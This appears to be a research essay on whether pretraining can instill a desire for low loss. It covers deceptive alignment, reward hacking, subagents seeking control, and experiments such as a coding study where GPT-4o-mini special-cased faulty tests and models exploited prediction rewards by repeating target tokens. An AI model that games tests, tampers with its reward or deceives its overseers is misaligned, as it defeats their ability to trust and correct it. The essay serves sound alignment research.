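G. and Lindsey found that steering the expected-loss signal in Llama barely changed the entropy of its predictions, which should have changed if high expected loss triggered computation that sharpened them. But they didn't measure how the network allocated its computation, and extra computation might change which token is most likely without changing the entropy. The finding that seven-layer transformers matched seven optimizer steps is also inconclusive, because averaging over many sequences would hide any extra computation on the difficult ones. A direct test would raise the expected-loss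 signal at one token in a base model, then check whether particular heads and units became more active and whether the actual loss fell.

### No credit for easier text

A model could also lower its loss by making the text more predictable. Training on a fixed corpus gives no credit for this because the model's outputs don't change the documents.

The credit is missing even when a model's outputs affect later documents, as in the case from *Non-myopia stories* where a model predicts badly at first to get easier text afterward. Changing a weight can then change the average loss in two ways, by altering how well the model predicts a given document and by altering which documents appear. Backpropagation treats the documents as fixed, so it computes only the effect on prediction.

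A habit can raise the loss on current documents but lower the average loss by making later documents easier to predict. Suppose a habit of distorting forecasts has strength h, between 0 and 1. It makes a share h of later documents easy, with a loss of 1, while the rest are hard, with a loss of 3. The distortion also adds h² to the loss on every document, so the average loss is 3 − 2h + h². At h = 0.5, strengthening the habit would lower the average loss at a rate of 1. But the gradient on the current documents includes only the h² term, so it is 2h = +1, and descent weakens the habit. Training ends at h = 0 with a loss of 3, although h = 1 would have given a loss of 2.

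This supports the credit-assignment argument for the kind of behaviour that would make a loss motive worrying. Gradient descent can measure the drawbacks of a tendency to arrange for easier text, but not the benefits.

### When a model's outputs return as data

People publish text that language models wrote, and later models train on some of it. Copying model text into training data does not by itself favor a low loss. If a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the words in them follow its own probabilities, so the changes to its scores cancel on average. With a limited number of samples, the model can still drift by chance.

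When developers filter training data, however, a trait can spread because it makes text easy to predict. Suppose a model writes equal amounts of plain and unusual prose, and developers who prefer predictable text keep 90 percent of the plain documents and 30 percent of the unusual ones. The next model's training data is then 75 percent plain prose. If that model writes in the same proportions and the developers apply the same filter again, the plain share of the training data rises to 90 percent. The filter acts as a reward of 1 for each document kept and 0 for each one discarded. The models don't need to represent loss, since each one only imitates its training data.

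A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts, which *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* treats as the exception to its argument. For example, a newspaper might print a model's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail. If the estimate is 95 percent, depositors panic and the bank fails 95 percent of the time, but if it is 5 percent, they stay calm and the bank fails 5 percent of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have the same average loss of 0.20, so accuracy alone doesn't favor either. A forecast of 50 percent might also be calibrated, but its average loss would be 0.69.

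Ordinary updates can move the model to one of the extremes anyway. Suppose a forecast of 60 percent leads to failure 75 percent of the time. The average push on the forecast's score is then 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15. This raises the next forecast, which makes failure even more likely. The loss falls as outcomes become more predictable, even though each update only corrected a forecast toward what had happened.

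Developers can supply the missing credit by choosing between whole models. Suppose they run several copies, let each one influence its own stream of data, and keep the copy with the lowest average loss. In the example with the distorting habit, they would choose a copy with h = 1 and a loss of 2 rather than one with h = 0 and a loss of 3. This selection counts both effects of the habit because it compares the resulting losses, including those on documents the copies helped create.

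## From using a loss signal to wanting low loss

A predictor that becomes less confident after three bad guesses in a garbled book is using information about its own losses, which improves its predictions. It meets both conditions in the credit-assignment argument, because it represents loss and acting on that representation helps. But it isn't trying to get low loss. Even if both conditions are necessary for a desire for low loss, they aren't sufficient, so anyone who predicts such a desire must explain how a useful signal would turn into a goal.

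### Evidence, target and goal

In the garbled book example, the network uses loss as evidence about the text. High loss on earlier words affects its next prediction just as odd spelling would. Nothing in the network ranks possible outputs by the loss they would bring, so it writes "rain" in the "banana" evaluation.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a contest entry about keeping AI systems open to correction, describes another model that uses a score without pursuing it. A decision transformer learns from recorded behaviour, such as chess games, with each move labelled by the reward still to come. It then plays like a strong or weak player depending on whether the reward value in its input is high or low. The model represents reward and uses it at every move, but a system that wanted reward would not play badly when given a low value.

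Low loss can also be the target of one subroutine. The small transformers that take gradient steps on an internal estimate are a simple case. Cohen and Hutter discuss a more ambitious case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to attend to, so a predictor might contain a part, which they call a subagent, that makes these decisions in order to predict accurately. When the text contains a long sum, the subagent might direct computation to carrying digits and away from the author's style.

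Cohen and Hutter address an argument, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), that such a subagent would try to gain control over humanity because control helps with most goals. They reply that the subagent needs some model of the effects of its choices. A narrow model covers only the computation that produces the current prediction, while a wider one includes effects on the outside world. Both fit the subagent's whole history, because its choices have never visibly affected the outside world before the prediction came out. Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to use the narrow model because it is much simpler.

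Cohen and Hutter argue that the wider model adds complexity even in a good language model, which already knows a lot about computers. That knowledge doesn't settle what would happen if the subagent chose differently, so something must still connect each possible choice to the state of a particular machine. They don't estimate how much complexity this connection adds, so their conclusion is less certain for a model trained on thousands of books about computers. In any case, this subagent chooses which calculations to run and aims for a prediction that fits the text. In the "banana" evaluation, it would try to predict "rain".

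A model has a loss motive only if low loss is a goal that governs the whole model's choice of output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss" among the things a language model might be. The paper describes each candidate by its "camera", the part of the world it tracks, and by how it turns its predictions of what the camera will show into an output. The loss-minimizing agent assumes it is in training, tracks which data points are in the training set, and chooses the output with the lowest cross-entropy against them. It needs this assumption because no training set exists after deployment. Another candidate, a general inductor, uses Bayes' rule to weigh many hypotheses about where its data comes from, and mixes their forecasts. This is the cookbook-or-manual calculation on a much larger scale, and it uses loss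 only as evidence.

Even the loss-minimizing agent might not have a loss motive in the sense used here. In the "banana" evaluation, it has to decide what the training set would contain. It writes "rain" if it takes the training set to be the documents, and "banana" if it takes it to be whatever the scoring program compares its output with. Agents with either interpretation fit the description, and ordinary training always gives them the same score.

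### Would a loss motive predict better?

In the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect training to find a desire for low loss anyway. He argued that once a system understands the world well, selecting the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he usually expects gradient descent to select that policy over time. He also held that if one model gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to produce the model with the lower loss. He thought this reason holds even though gradient descent might get stuck somewhere, but he agreed that it is not a theorem.

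Turner replied that a model's lower loss may explain why training should produce that model without describing how training causes this. He added that supervised learning, which includes next-token prediction, seems very different from reinforcement learning.

Christiano's argument depends on a gap between reward and the task. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden said that an AI system learning from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Small gaps of this kind throughout training would favor reward over any other target. Steve Byrnes replied that other factors may matter too. For example, regularization could favor a policy that earns slightly less reward.

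Next-token training also has a gap between predicting what people write and getting low loss. Suppose the program that collects web pages cuts off the text at 2 percent of page breaks. A model of what people write might give a cut a probability of 0.0001, while a model of the collected text gives it 0.02. The second model's loss is about 0.09 nats lower per page break on average, so training favors predicting the text as collected, including its faults, over predicting what a sensible author would write. Hubinger and colleagues treat the collection process as part of a language model's "camera", the process by which the world becomes internet text that is then scraped, filtered and split into tokens.

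Christiano's argument carries over to prediction, but there it favors better data modelling. It would also favor a loss motive only if modelling the collected text well differed from getting low loss on it. Suppose the model in the vet example believes its forecast of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.1 for "parrot", and looks for the output with the lowest expected loss by those beliefs. Reporting its beliefs gives an expected loss of 0.80 nats. A bolder forecast of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 gives 0.84, and a more cautious one of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 gives 0.82. Every other forecast is also worse, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what it believes.

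A model that chooses its output to minimize expected loss therefore outputs the beliefs it started with. This is true even if those beliefs are badly wrong, so wanting low loss would not help an imperfect predictor either, at least when choosing its output. Information about loss can still help a model form better beliefs or decide what to compute, but in those cases it serves as evidence or as a subroutine's target.

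A fault in the training program wouldn't create the missing gap. If the "banana" fault had affected training, but only on files with a notice at the top, a model without any motive would have learned that "banana" follows such notices. Any regular difference between the text and the score is a regularity in the labels, which the model can learn like any other.

Knowing about its own training might still improve a model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could help it model how developers chose the data, predict text by other AI systems, or predict its own past outputs when they appear in the data. They expect that adding this knowledge will eventually be the most efficient improvement left for gradient descent to make. A model with this knowledge would have much of what it needs to act on a desire for low loss, but gradient descent would reinforce the knowledge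 because it helps predict text.

### The simplicity argument

If a data modeller and a loss-minimizing agent get the same score, which one emerges depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. One proposed bias is toward simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is an unusually simple goal for a model that already understands the world. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, and once a model can do that, they think the goal of minimizing cross-entropy "should be almost trivial to encode". A goal such as satisfying human preferences needs a long specification even in a model that knows all the relevant facts.

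They offer this as good news because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model has an unrelated long-term goal and predicts well during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. One reason to expect deception is that a simple unrelated goal might take less information to encode than a complicated intended one. That reason is much weaker if the intended goal is prediction and prediction is just as simple. The same reasoning can support the case that training could instill a desire for low loss, since a goal that takes almost no extra information to encode might be easy for training to find.

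But the paper mostly compares honest prediction with deception. It groups the loss-minimizing agent with the general inductor and with a model that predicts what particular real-world sources will show, and it doesn't argue that the agent is the most likely of the three. Minimizing cross-entropy may well be simpler than a hidden plan to gain power. The loss-minimizing agent still has one more step than a network that outputs its forecast directly, and that step returns the forecast unchanged.

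Hubinger and colleagues say that a predictive model needs more than the objective "minimize cross-entropy loss", because it must also specify which stream of data it is predicting and what to do in unfamiliar cases. They suspect that the simplest solution is a general inductor that works this out from the evidence. A loss-minimizing agent would also need the concepts of a training set and of being in training. A model that has read about machine learning may have both concepts, but it would still have to connect them to its output. Nobody has measured how much information that would take in a real network, so we can't use the simplicity argument to assign a probability to a loss motive.

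Cohen and Hutter answer a related argument, which they trace to Krueger (2019). In their restatement, doing a task optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. A system that learns to imitate people might therefore model some of the actions it has seen as optimal, and then act optimally itself in similar situations. For many tasks, acting optimally would involve gaining control over humanity to ensure success.

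They reply that a predictor has to fit its whole dataset, and that a model would be strange if it treated people as ordinary in most contexts and as perfect optimizers in a few. The training data contains plenty of evidence against the optimal description. No human has ever taken over the world to make certain of achieving a goal, as a perfect optimizer would, and even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from such an optimizer.

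This is a strong answer to Krueger's argument, but it fails as an argument against a model wanting low loss. Krueger's argument is about the goals of people in the data, and the data records what those people did. A model that aims at low loss and a model that predicts the text give the same outputs on every training example, so no example counts against either. The loss-minimizing description also applies unchanged in every context, without the awkward exceptions that Cohen and Hutter object to.

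Their argument against deceptive alignment is more useful here. They argue that during training, a deceptive subagent would only have to endorse the output of the part that makes predictions. "A rock could do that," they write, and they expect training to replace the subagent with something constant or reuse its weights to handle exceptions. A loss motive would do just as little, since it would only pass on a forecast that other parts had made. If its weights could improve predictions elsewhere, gradient descent would tend to change them. Otherwise they could survive, unless weight decay removed them. The argument is therefore a reason not to expect a loss motive, but it doesn't rule one out, because a network with billions of weights can contain some waste.

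### Many motives, one training record

A commenter explaining Turner's essay, drawing on earlier discussions, called the difficulty an "identifiability gap" because many kinds of thinking are compatible with the same reward. A computation that earns reward as a side effect of doing the task competently gets the same reinforcement as one that aims at reward. So good performance alone isn't enough reason to expect that an agent pursues reward. Turner's example of the red object illustrates the same point.

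The problem is worse for prediction than for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, Finnveden's small gaps might eventually separate reward from the task, but in ordinary next-token training there is no such gap between the recorded loss and the fit to the collected text. A model might also predict well because it cares about pleasing its developers, or because it cares about nothing and its weights just compute forecasts. If someone thought before training that the odds against a loss motive were 20 to 1, an excellent record of prediction would not change those odds.

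For the same reason, the record is no evidence against a loss motive. If every candidate motive fits the record, the conclusion depends on the prior odds, which come from guesses about simplicity and about which computations form early. The reply shows that low loss alone is no reason to expect a loss motive. It can't show that such a motive is impossible, and showing that it is unlikely would take another argument.

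Turner also argues that real training doesn't find the lowest possible loss. In a later exchange with Hubinger, he objected to the common practice of describing an algorithm in English, judging that it would get a lower loss, and concluding that gradient descent will find it. He pointed out that developers often stop training early. He also cited knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger network's output probabilities. A small network trained this way reaches a substantially lower loss than the same network trained on the data alone until it stops improving. The small network could therefore represent a better solution than the one ordinary training found.

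Hubinger answered that he was treating good performance as a constraint and asking which algorithm would most easily satisfy it. He agreed that a model is under no pressure to try internally to do well in training, since it can do well without thinking about training. Turner said no one knows whether gradient descent selects for a combination of loss and inductive biases in the way Hubinger's reasoning requires.

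Distillation is good evidence that networks fall short of their best loss, but it doesn't show which computations are missing. In the discussion of reward, Christiano had already agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies and asked which particular failures would change the conclusion. The shortfall also makes it harder to rule motives out. Suppose a training run ends 0.05 nats above the best loss the network could reach, and a stray motive distorts the forecasts enough to add 0.001 nats. The gradient opposes the motive, but other improvements would lower the loss far more, and training may end before it removes the motive. Imperfect training is therefore a reason to doubt both that a loss motive must appear if it would lower the loss and that it must disappear if it would raise the loss.

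### Telling the two predictors apart

The "banana" evaluation, as it stands, can't prove a desire for low loss. A model may write "banana" because it treats the notice as an instruction, and a data modeller might also write it because documents that begin with such notices often continue that way.

A better experiment would vary the notice while keeping the weather report and the weights fixed. One version would state that the program scores this model's predictions against "banana", and another that the program scores a different model in this way. The expected probabilities of "banana" are roughly these:

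| Notice at the top of the file | Data modelling | Loss motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | About 0.0001 | About 0.0001 |
| The program scores a different model against "banana" | Higher if similar documents contain "banana" | About the same as for data modelling |
| The program scores this model against "banana" | About the same as for the different model | Close to 1 |

The comparison works only if the model takes "this model" to mean itself, and a network trained only on text may not. Before treating a low probability of "banana" as evidence against a motive, researchers would have to check that the model can work out what loss the program would record for each answer. Otherwise a model that wants low loss would fail the test because it didn't know which answer would give it low loss.

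A model can also write "banana" because it is predicting a character who wants low loss. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* distinguishes goals in the text a model generates from the model's own goals. A predictor can continue a story about a scheming machine without sharing the machine's aims. According to the essay, if the model itself had a goal that extended beyond the current prediction, that goal would bias its forecasts away from good calibration. If the goal were low recorded loss, the bias should appear whenever the model expected it to lower that loss, in weather reports, recipes and legal documents as well as in stories about AI systems. The essay allows an exception for self-fulfilling predictions, where several forecasts can be equally well calibrated. It outlines possible tests, which were not completed in time for the contest.

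Another test would check whether a model accepts higher loss now to get lower loss later. Hubinger and colleagues' list also includes an agent that maximizes its predictive accuracy over a long period, and such an agent might make this trade. Researchers could tell a model that a wrong answer on the first page will bring simple, easily predicted documents afterward, then check whether its loss on that page rises. They would again need a control in which the notice is about a different model, because a data modeller might also expect wrong answers after such a notice.

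Behavioural tests may not be enough for very capable models. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the related worry that a predictor might treat the rest of the world as a resource for making predictions. They think it would be very difficult to detect this from behaviour without misleading the model about its situation. Researchers could also look inside the network for activity that represents the loss the program will record for "banana", then lower that value while leaving the model's beliefs about the weather report unchanged. If the probability of "banana" rose, the output would depend on expected loss, as a desire for low loss requires. The steering experiments by G. and Lindsey changed a different quantity, a signal of surprise at past words.

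It is unclear whether anyone tried a test of this kind on a purely pretrained model in 2025 or 2026. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) examines a related question, whether a transformer uses its computation at one token to prepare information for later ones, even if the current prediction doesn't need it. Transformers learned to do this on an artificial task that required it. The study also used myopic training, in which the computation at each position gets credit only for the prediction made there. The results suggest that language models about the size of GPT-2 do little deliberate preparation, and that larger models do more.

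A network that stores a character's name for use ten words later is looking ahead, but it is still modelling the text, so this is not evidence that it wants low loss. Experiments on reward-seeking can't settle the question either if they use models that have already been through reinforcement learning, because that training may have produced any motive found.

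## Training that rewards reasoning about the score

In ordinary next-token training, a model chooses only its prediction. Some newer methods have the model write out its reasoning first and reward the reasoning when it leads to a good prediction. The documents are still fixed, but the model now chooses its reasoning too, and a thought such as "the likeliest continuation is" can receive credit. Premise 4 is only that the conditions for a loss motive fail in ordinary training, so it doesn't cover these methods.

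### Thinking before predicting

Quiet-STaR (Zelikman et al., 2024) rewards a language model for writing rationales that help it predict the next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong et al., 2025) reports that models tended to exploit this reward by repeating the target token in the rationale.

Dong and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that a smaller model could easily predict. At each remaining position, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess at what came next. The reward was 1 if the guess matched the document exactly and stopped at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise.

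*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) rewards a thought for how much it lowers the loss. The network predicts the next token after generating a thought, while a slowly updated average of its recent weights predicts the same token without one. The reward is the token's log probability with the thought minus its log probability without it. If the next token is "parrot" and the thought raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss falls from 2.303 to 0.916 and the reward is 1.386.

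The method drops the usual next-token gradient. It treats the reward as a fixed number and updates the network only through the tokens of the thought. Loss here scales the update for whatever the model has just done, as reward does in Turner's essay.

The two rewards favor different forecasts. Take the vet example, with probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.1 for "parrot". If the model is rewarded only for a correct guess, it should answer "dog" every time and be right 70 percent of the time. Guessing in proportion to its beliefs would make it right only 54 percent of the time. Describing the text well and scoring well therefore require different outputs, unlike in ordinary next-token training. The difference is small, and the model can easily exploit it without thinking about reward by always giving the most likely word, which is also what the prompt asks for.

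The reward based on loss leaves no such gap in the final forecast. A thought that raised the model's probability for "dog" to 0.99 and cut the other two to 0.005 each would receive an average reward of −0.79 if the original beliefs were accurate.

### One update

Suppose the document mentioned a birdcage a few lines before "The vet examined the", and the next word is "parrot". The model writes four thoughts. Without a thought, it gives "parrot" a probability of 0.1.

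| Thought | Probability of "parrot" after it | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A cage appears earlier in the document" | 0.60 | +1.79 | +1.79 |
| "The likeliest continuation is something that lives in a cage" | 0.40 | +1.39 | +1.25 |
| "The likeliest continuation is a common pet" | 0.05 | −0.69 | −1.52 |
| "Vets mostly see dogs" | 0.05 | −0.69 | −1.52 |

The advantage is a thought's reward minus the average reward of the group, here 0.45. Hatamizadeh and colleagues multiply this difference by 4/3 for a group of four, because the average includes the thought's own reward, which makes the difference smaller.

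Every token in a thought then gets a push in proportion to that thought's advantage. If the word "cage" had a probability of 0.2 when the model wrote it in the top thought, its score gets a push of 1.79 × 0.8, or 1.43. (The full method also averages over the length of the thought and limits the size of each update.) The word "parrot" gets no direct push, so its probability changes only because the same weights produce both the thoughts and the forecast.

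Two of the thoughts, one good and one bad, open with "The likeliest continuation is". The phrase gets +1.25 from the good one and −1.52 from the bad one, so this update makes it slightly less likely. Over many updates, the phrase becomes more likely only if thoughts that contain it do better than thoughts that don't. If the phrase doesn't affect how well thoughts do, the increases and decreases cancel out.

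Premise 3 therefore still holds as a rough rule, since a thought has to improve predictions to earn lasting credit, but it now excludes much less. A model that chooses its forecast by expected loss can only report its existing beliefs. Choosing thoughts by expected loss, however, can improve the forecast. The model could think about the cage, about vets in general or about the author's habits, and some of these will lower the loss more than others. Estimating which will help most is useful, and training can reward a disposition to choose thoughts by that estimate. This disposition might remain a subroutine that aims at an accurate forecast, without becoming a goal that governs the whole model.

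### Why the starting point matters more

Training can reward a thought only once the model has written it, so premise 1 is closer to the truth here than in ordinary prediction, at least for the words of a thought. The network's internal connections, however, still change in proportion to activity and error.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a model chooses between two phrases using one adjustable score, and the right phrase starts with a low probability p. Under prediction, the average push on the score is 1 − p. A reward of 1 for the right phrase and 0 for the other multiplies that push by p, giving p(1 − p), as in the earlier "parrot" example. The table shows how long the right phrase takes to reach a probability of one half, measured as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

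| Starting probability | Trained by prediction | Trained by reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 10,017 |

Making the phrase a hundred times rarer less than doubles the time needed to learn it under prediction, but multiplies that time by about 93 under reward. Practical methods rescale their rewards and sample many attempts, so the real figures will differ. But reinforcement learning can easily fail to strengthen a habit of reasoning that a model almost never shows at the start, even when it makes a slightly more common habit frequent.

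Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics, because the strategies a model explores first can determine the solution it learns. Pretraining largely determines which strategies those are. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes next-token prediction as setting the initial policy for later reinforcement learning, and proposes changing the prediction objective so that the policy explores better.

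### What happened to the thoughts

In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the model at first predicted much less accurately when it thought before predicting. On the easiest of three groups of test tokens, the untrained model was right 41.6 percent of the time without thinking and 3.3 percent with it. After training, its accuracy with thinking was 45.1 percent. On the hardest group, accuracy with thinking rose from 1.4 to 23.8 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for the untrained model predicting directly.

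Some of the initial failure may have come from confusion about the task, because accuracy before training varied between 3 and 6 percent with the wording of the prompt. At least one of eight attempts was right at 8.5 to 19 percent of positions, again depending on the wording. When all eight attempts fail, they earn the same reward, so comparing them doesn't show how to update the model. Training still amplified the rare successes until thinking became an advantage. The starting model had already learned to reason at length, so training did not have to create that ability from scratch.

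Hatamizadeh and colleagues' method raised a 1.7-billion-weight base model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0 percent, while continued pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. Since writing out thoughts takes a lot of computation, they also compared the methods using equal amounts of it. On one reasoning dataset, a model trained on 170 million tokens with thoughts averaged 43.4 percent, and one trained on 6 billion tokens without them averaged 38.0. Increasing the limit on the length of thoughts from 64 to 2,048 tokens raised the average from 11.5 to 42.2 percent.

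Better predictions don't show what the model was reasoning about. Dong and colleagues examined 200 responses from the trained model by counting keywords in six groups, with words such as "alternatively" marking a change of strategy and "probably" marking a hypothesis. None of the groups covers rewards, grading or accuracy. The trained model used words from the hypothesis group 161.8 percent more, and words from the deduction group 26.2 percent more, than the original model did in 200 responses where it solved the problems in the ordinary way. Because the two sets of responses differed in task as well as training, the comparison can't show which habits the reward amplified.

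In the paper's sample thoughts, the model mostly writes about the document. It writes that a section on calculating vectors has just given the formulas, and that "examples" or "steps" often follow "we can go over some". It also writes that it needs to work out the next token, but the prompt had told it to find the most probable one. A proper test would remove that instruction, count the statements about being right or being scored in thoughts from before and after training, and check whether deleting those statements made the predictions worse.

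### A model that has already read about rewards

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining and rewards a model for following instructions or solving problems rather than for predicting text. By then, the model has trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. Turner mentioned this case in one sentence of *Reward is not the optimization target*, saying that pretraining changes a system's initial computations in a way he had "not yet tried to analyze".

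In December 2025 Turner withdrew part of his argument. He had reasoned that a system would learn about reward only after training had given it other concerns, much as people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement could strengthen a tendency to seek reward from the start. Turner also worries that models learn from their training text that clever AI systems chase reward, and then act on the stereotype. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

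So even in its original form, premise 2 offers little protection at this stage. The model has the concept of a score, and the probability that it writes a sentence about what a grader will score highly is well above zero. It is still uncertain how often such sentences lead to a higher reward.

Other critics think Turner's conclusion covers too few learners to matter. His 2023 note limited the essay to model-free policy gradients, and these critics point out that capable agents plan. A game-playing program that searches through future moves chooses among them by their expected result, and it is hard to describe this as anything but optimizing for that result. The critics add that even a model-free method can train a network that learns from reward while it runs.

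In a simple example, a network repeatedly pulls one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent, but occasionally these rates swap. A network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and after a swap it keeps doing so until further training changes its weights. A network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as input, can learn during training to detect a swap even after its weights are frozen. Each unrewarded pull of the left lever is four times as likely after a swap as before. If the odds start at 100 to 1 against a swap, four unrewarded pulls in a row make them 256 to 100 in favor, so the network should change levers.

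The objection shows that we can't infer what a trained network does from the training algorithm alone. It doesn't show that the network wants reward in Turner's sense, because the only task in a lever game is getting reward, so no choice in the game could distinguish pursuing reward from pursuing the task. The memory network also needs its rewards as input, whereas a model in ordinary pretraining never receives its recorded losses.

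### Rewarding honest answers with suspect reasons

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested, in a small coding experiment, whether training can strengthen a model's reasoning about a test without ever rewarding the behaviour that reasoning might lead to. The experiment gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simple programming problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model would have to write special code for the wrong case, which the experimenters counted as a hack.

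They gave the model a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and warned that it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this prompt, it hacked 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with an automated judge and a manual check. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by an honest solution. They then trained the model on these examples without the system prompt.

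The trained model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the experimenters kept the system prompt in the training examples, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. The likely reason for the difference is that training without the prompt taught the model to reason about passing the tests without being prompted to. The reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the 146 examples, included an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and identified one as incorrect in 20 percent. In one example, the model considered adding a workaround for the incorrect cases, then decided to write the correct logic first.

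The effect also appeared in other models, so it wasn't only due to a hidden trace in the text GPT-4o-mini had generated. Training on the same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, but by less than training with the system prompt left in. One commenter suggested that a model that rarely considers hacking learns to consider it, while a model that already does so learns mainly from the honest endings.

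Turner, who mentored the project and had suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad behavior, counted the result as evidence for the view that reward reinforces earlier computations. The experiment shows that training on good answers can strengthen the written reasons that came before them. A commenter objected that the written reasoning differs from the network's internal computation. Gradients favor whatever change most easily makes the same tokens more likely, and that change may involve a different computation from the one that produced them. The objection is fair and agrees with the mathematics of the update.

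The experimenters trained the model to predict a filtered set of texts token by token, rather than using reinforcement learning, so the gradient on the phrase "passes all tests" was the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. A model can therefore pick up score-directed reasoning from plain prediction if the text contains it. The experimenters had used a prompt to put that reasoning into the text, so they amplified a tendency they had first induced. After training, they measured how often the model hacked but not how often it thought about tests. Several commenters asked for a comparison with training on the solutions alone, which would show how much of the effect came from the written thoughts.

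### Many tasks and one common habit

Reasoning about the score might also spread because it is useful on many tasks at once. *Physics of RL* (March 2026) presents a toy model of this idea, in which each attempt at a task either contains reasoning about reward or doesn't. The model tracks how often each kind of attempt occurs, how well it does, and how fast it improves with practice. In the model, both the habit of reasoning about reward and the skill of acting on that reasoning can carry over from one task to others.

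On a single task, reasoning about reward wins out over direct skill if it starts with an advantage and direct skill doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win out without an initial advantage if it improves much faster. With more tasks, training on each one can also strengthen the habit of reasoning about reward on the others. Suppose each task gives the habit the same push, and a tenth of that push carries over to each other task. With 100 tasks, the habit on each task then gets 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9 times the push it would get from that task alone. Since the push under reward is proportional to how often the habit occurs, a habit about eleven times rarer would get the same initial push. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of trade-off in simulations. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be for it to win out, and the boundary between winning and losing is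 close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

This lends some support to the worry about broad training that Turner had raised and answered in 2022. But the toy model assumes that reasoning about reward brings an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as direct skill, so the spread of the habit is not surprising. A commenter also pointed out that the model includes no penalty for the extra reasoning. If a system has to solve each task anyway, thinking about reward may be wasted computation that training removes. Another commenter noted that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, and nobody takes that as a sign of reward-seeking.

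No one trained a language model to test these equations. *Physics of RL* reports that reasoning about reward had emerged on its own in earlier training work, which motivated the mathematical model. It also proposes experiments to check the assumptions one at a time. Researchers could raise the starting rate of reasoning about reward by fine-tuning, choose tasks where it helps by a known amount, and test whether more varied tasks make up for a lower starting rate.

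### Gaming a test and wanting a reward

Language models often exploit faulty tests, and many readers took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. In his December 2025 reply, he distinguishes two behaviors that people call reward hacking. One is gaming the specification of the task, as when a model writes the expected answers straight into its code. The other is optimizing reward, as when a model tampers with the reward signal or searches for whatever would maximize its particular grader's score. Turner says his original essay was about optimizing reward, and he thinks nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming.

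The distinction is sound, and the coding experiment illustrates it well. A model that writes a special case to pass a wrong test may do so out of a habit of satisfying tests, or because it took the test as an instruction. What models write about their own motives is ambiguous too. Turner notes that "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of AI systems in the training text, or a step toward some other goal. He concludes that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to identify its main motive, and that researchers need to test for motives more carefully.

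Turner's reply is less reassuring about which motives training favors, because many still fit the same training record, as the behavioral selection model of December 2025 makes explicit. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, builds on that model and divides the motives that training favors most into three families. Some systems aim at reward or something close to it. Others pursue a long-term goal and seek reward only as a means to it, and still others have a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn just as much reward. Which motives a system develops depends on factors such as simplicity, and on which habits formed first.

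The first family can include systems that care about the reward for a whole episode, systems that care only about the rewards that follow their current action, and systems that want developers to keep using them and would give up reward for that. The first two behave identically in training when the only reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models. Redwood Research argues that there is no special reason to treat reward-seeking as the default, since these neighbouring goals are about as simple and fit the training record about as well. Like Turner, it excludes rote tricks such as hard-coding test answers.

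*Fitness-Seekers* also describes an "honest test", a practical counterpart to the "banana" evaluation. Developers give a system real control over its training process inside an isolated container, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about current reward should do this even if developers will then decline to release it. But the test requires the system to believe what developers tell it, and a system trained against failing such tests may learn not to.

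### What carries back to next-token loss

A sampled thought is an action. The model could have written a different one, and the better thought gets more reward. In ordinary pretraining, which uses cross-entropy on fixed text, the model's only output is its forecast, and a desire for low loss leaves that forecast unchanged. The argument about loss is strongest on this point. The multiplier for varied tasks doesn't affect it, because if a habit improves each prediction by zero, 10.9 times the push is still zero, however many kinds of text the training data contains. Experiments in which reinforcement learning strengthens talk of reward are therefore no evidence that pretraining strengthens a desire for low loss.

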